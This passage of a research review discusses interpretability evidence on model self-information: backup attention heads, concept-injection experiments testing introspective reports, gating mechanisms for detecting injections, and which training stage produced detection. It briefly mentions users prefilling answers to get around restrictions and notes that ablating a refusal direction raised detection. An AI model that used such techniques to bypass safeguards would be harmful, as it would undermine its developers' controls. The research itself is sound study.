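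Rushing and Nanda report that these backups also copy names in ordinary text. The backups could therefore have lowered the loss during training without ever replacing a missing head. Rushing and Nanda speculate that a head which copies the name also signals that it has been copied, and that a later head copies the name if that signal is absent.

Compensation can grow during training without training favouring it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that compensation for one name-copying head increased as a model was fine-tuned on this task. It suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads may be responsible. But if fine-tuning strengthened name-copying in general, that would also leave more heads able to take over.

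On present evidence, compensation for a missing part is a by-product, but the ordinary corrections it depends on may well use recruited self-information. Researchers could use frequent checkpoints to test the natural-dropout conjecture by checking whether training steps damage components and whether later layers then gain strength because they reduce the resulting loss.

### Reports of injected states

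A model's reports about its own states look more like self-representation than a neuron that shrinks scores does. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested such reports by planting a known state in a model. To get a pattern that stands for a concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

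A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection *before* mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had just written "dust" for no reason could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When there was no injection, the ordinary released models almost never reported one, with no false reports in 100 trials.

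Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, but among the other Claude models success did not closely follow general ability. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes raised many false alarms, and some outperformed the released versions. None of the base models, trained only to predict text, had a success rate above its false-alarm rate.

Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes. They did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test by Victor Godet in which injections made Mistral-22B more likely to answer yes to both the introspection question and control questions. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections at above-chance rates when the task did not call for a yes or no.

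Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to something models encounter in use. The researchers inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but it did so less often if the researchers had injected the matching concept into its activations before the word appeared. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect. The model seems to compare the word with an earlier state that carries information about what it was going to say.

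In this case, training may have favored using the information. Users sometimes write the start of a model's answer to get around its restrictions, and Lindsey notes that developers train models to resist this. A state that distinguished the words the model intended from words inserted by a user would help it resist. But the evidence comes only from the finished model, and a state that tracked which words fit the conversation might have helped just as much.

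### What the injection detector does

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that models can detect injections, but have narrowed what this shows. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that open models often notice that something is wrong but make up which concept was injected. Part of this detection may occur because the changed activations lead the model to assign the text a low probability. By contrast, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen-32B's middle layers carried information about an earlier injection that its answers denied. An accurate explanation in the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

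*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma3-27B detects injections. In the layers after the injection, a very large number of features, called "evidence carriers", each respond to changes in some preferred direction. They suppress later "gates", which otherwise make the model deny an injection. Holding the main gates at their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Naming the injected concept depended on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

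This looks like a general anomaly detector. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues made this criticism in 2026 and asked for evidence of a separate second-order process. The paper's answer is that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

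What the detector did during training matters more to the question of function than whether the process should be called "introspection". Models do not normally encounter injected patterns in training, so training can't have favoured the detector for catching them. Training may have favoured it for catching some natural mismatch between an internal state and the conversation, but researchers haven't identified one.

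A model may predict its own behaviour accurately without any state whose function is to track that particular model. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model predicts itself well because it predicts similar models well and resembles itself most of all. They found no further advantage from being the same model. This fits the result that one Llama model could explain a closely related Llama model as well as a copy of that model could.

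### Which stage of training produced the detector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used public checkpoints from each stage of OLMo-3.1-32B's training to test when detection first appears. The base model could not tell injection trials from ordinary ones. The detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 9.8 points above it after direct preference optimization.

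The researchers repeated preference training on 5,000 pairs of answers and got a difference of 14.4 points. Training only on the preferred answers gave −13.5 points, and shuffling the preferences gave about zero, so the contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter. No particular subject matter was necessary, and each kind of data produced some detection by itself.

In the finished Gemma model, the most important gate was most active without an injection, and its activity fell when researchers injected a concept in either direction. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, so post-training apparently produced much of the gating as well as the willingness to report.

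Gemma does not show all of this ability by default. Removing the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector on 400 concepts raised detection of 100 new ones by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. The vector mostly amplified existing mechanisms, so brief rewarded training can build on self-information that ordinary training already produced.

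It is plausible that preference training taught the model when to deny things, and that the gates' function is to produce that denial. Their sensitivity to strange internal states would then be a by-product. This conclusion would change if suppressing the gates had helped the model choose better answers in preference training *because* its internal state was unusual.

### Histories inferred from finished networks

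Most of this evidence comes from fully trained networks. Stolfo and colleagues infer from large weights that entropy neurons were useful, and McGrath and colleagues can only conjecture why compensation arose. The OLMo checkpoints show when layers began to correct one another and when detection appeared, but not why.

Retraining with shuffled signals would be fairly practical here, since GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M have entropy neurons and are small enough to retrain. The neurons might form in different places during retraining, so an engineer would have to shuffle the inputs to the whole part of the last layer that regulates entropy.

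For injected states, the engineer could start from OLMo's fine-tuned checkpoint and repeat only the preference training on 5,000 pairs. In one copy, the developing gates would receive the evidence carriers' activity from an unrelated conversation. If the gates developed just as strongly and the model learned the preferences equally well, the gates' link to the evidence carriers would look like a by-product. If the model learned the preferences less well, the engineer would next look for the ordinary internal states that the link had been helping it detect.
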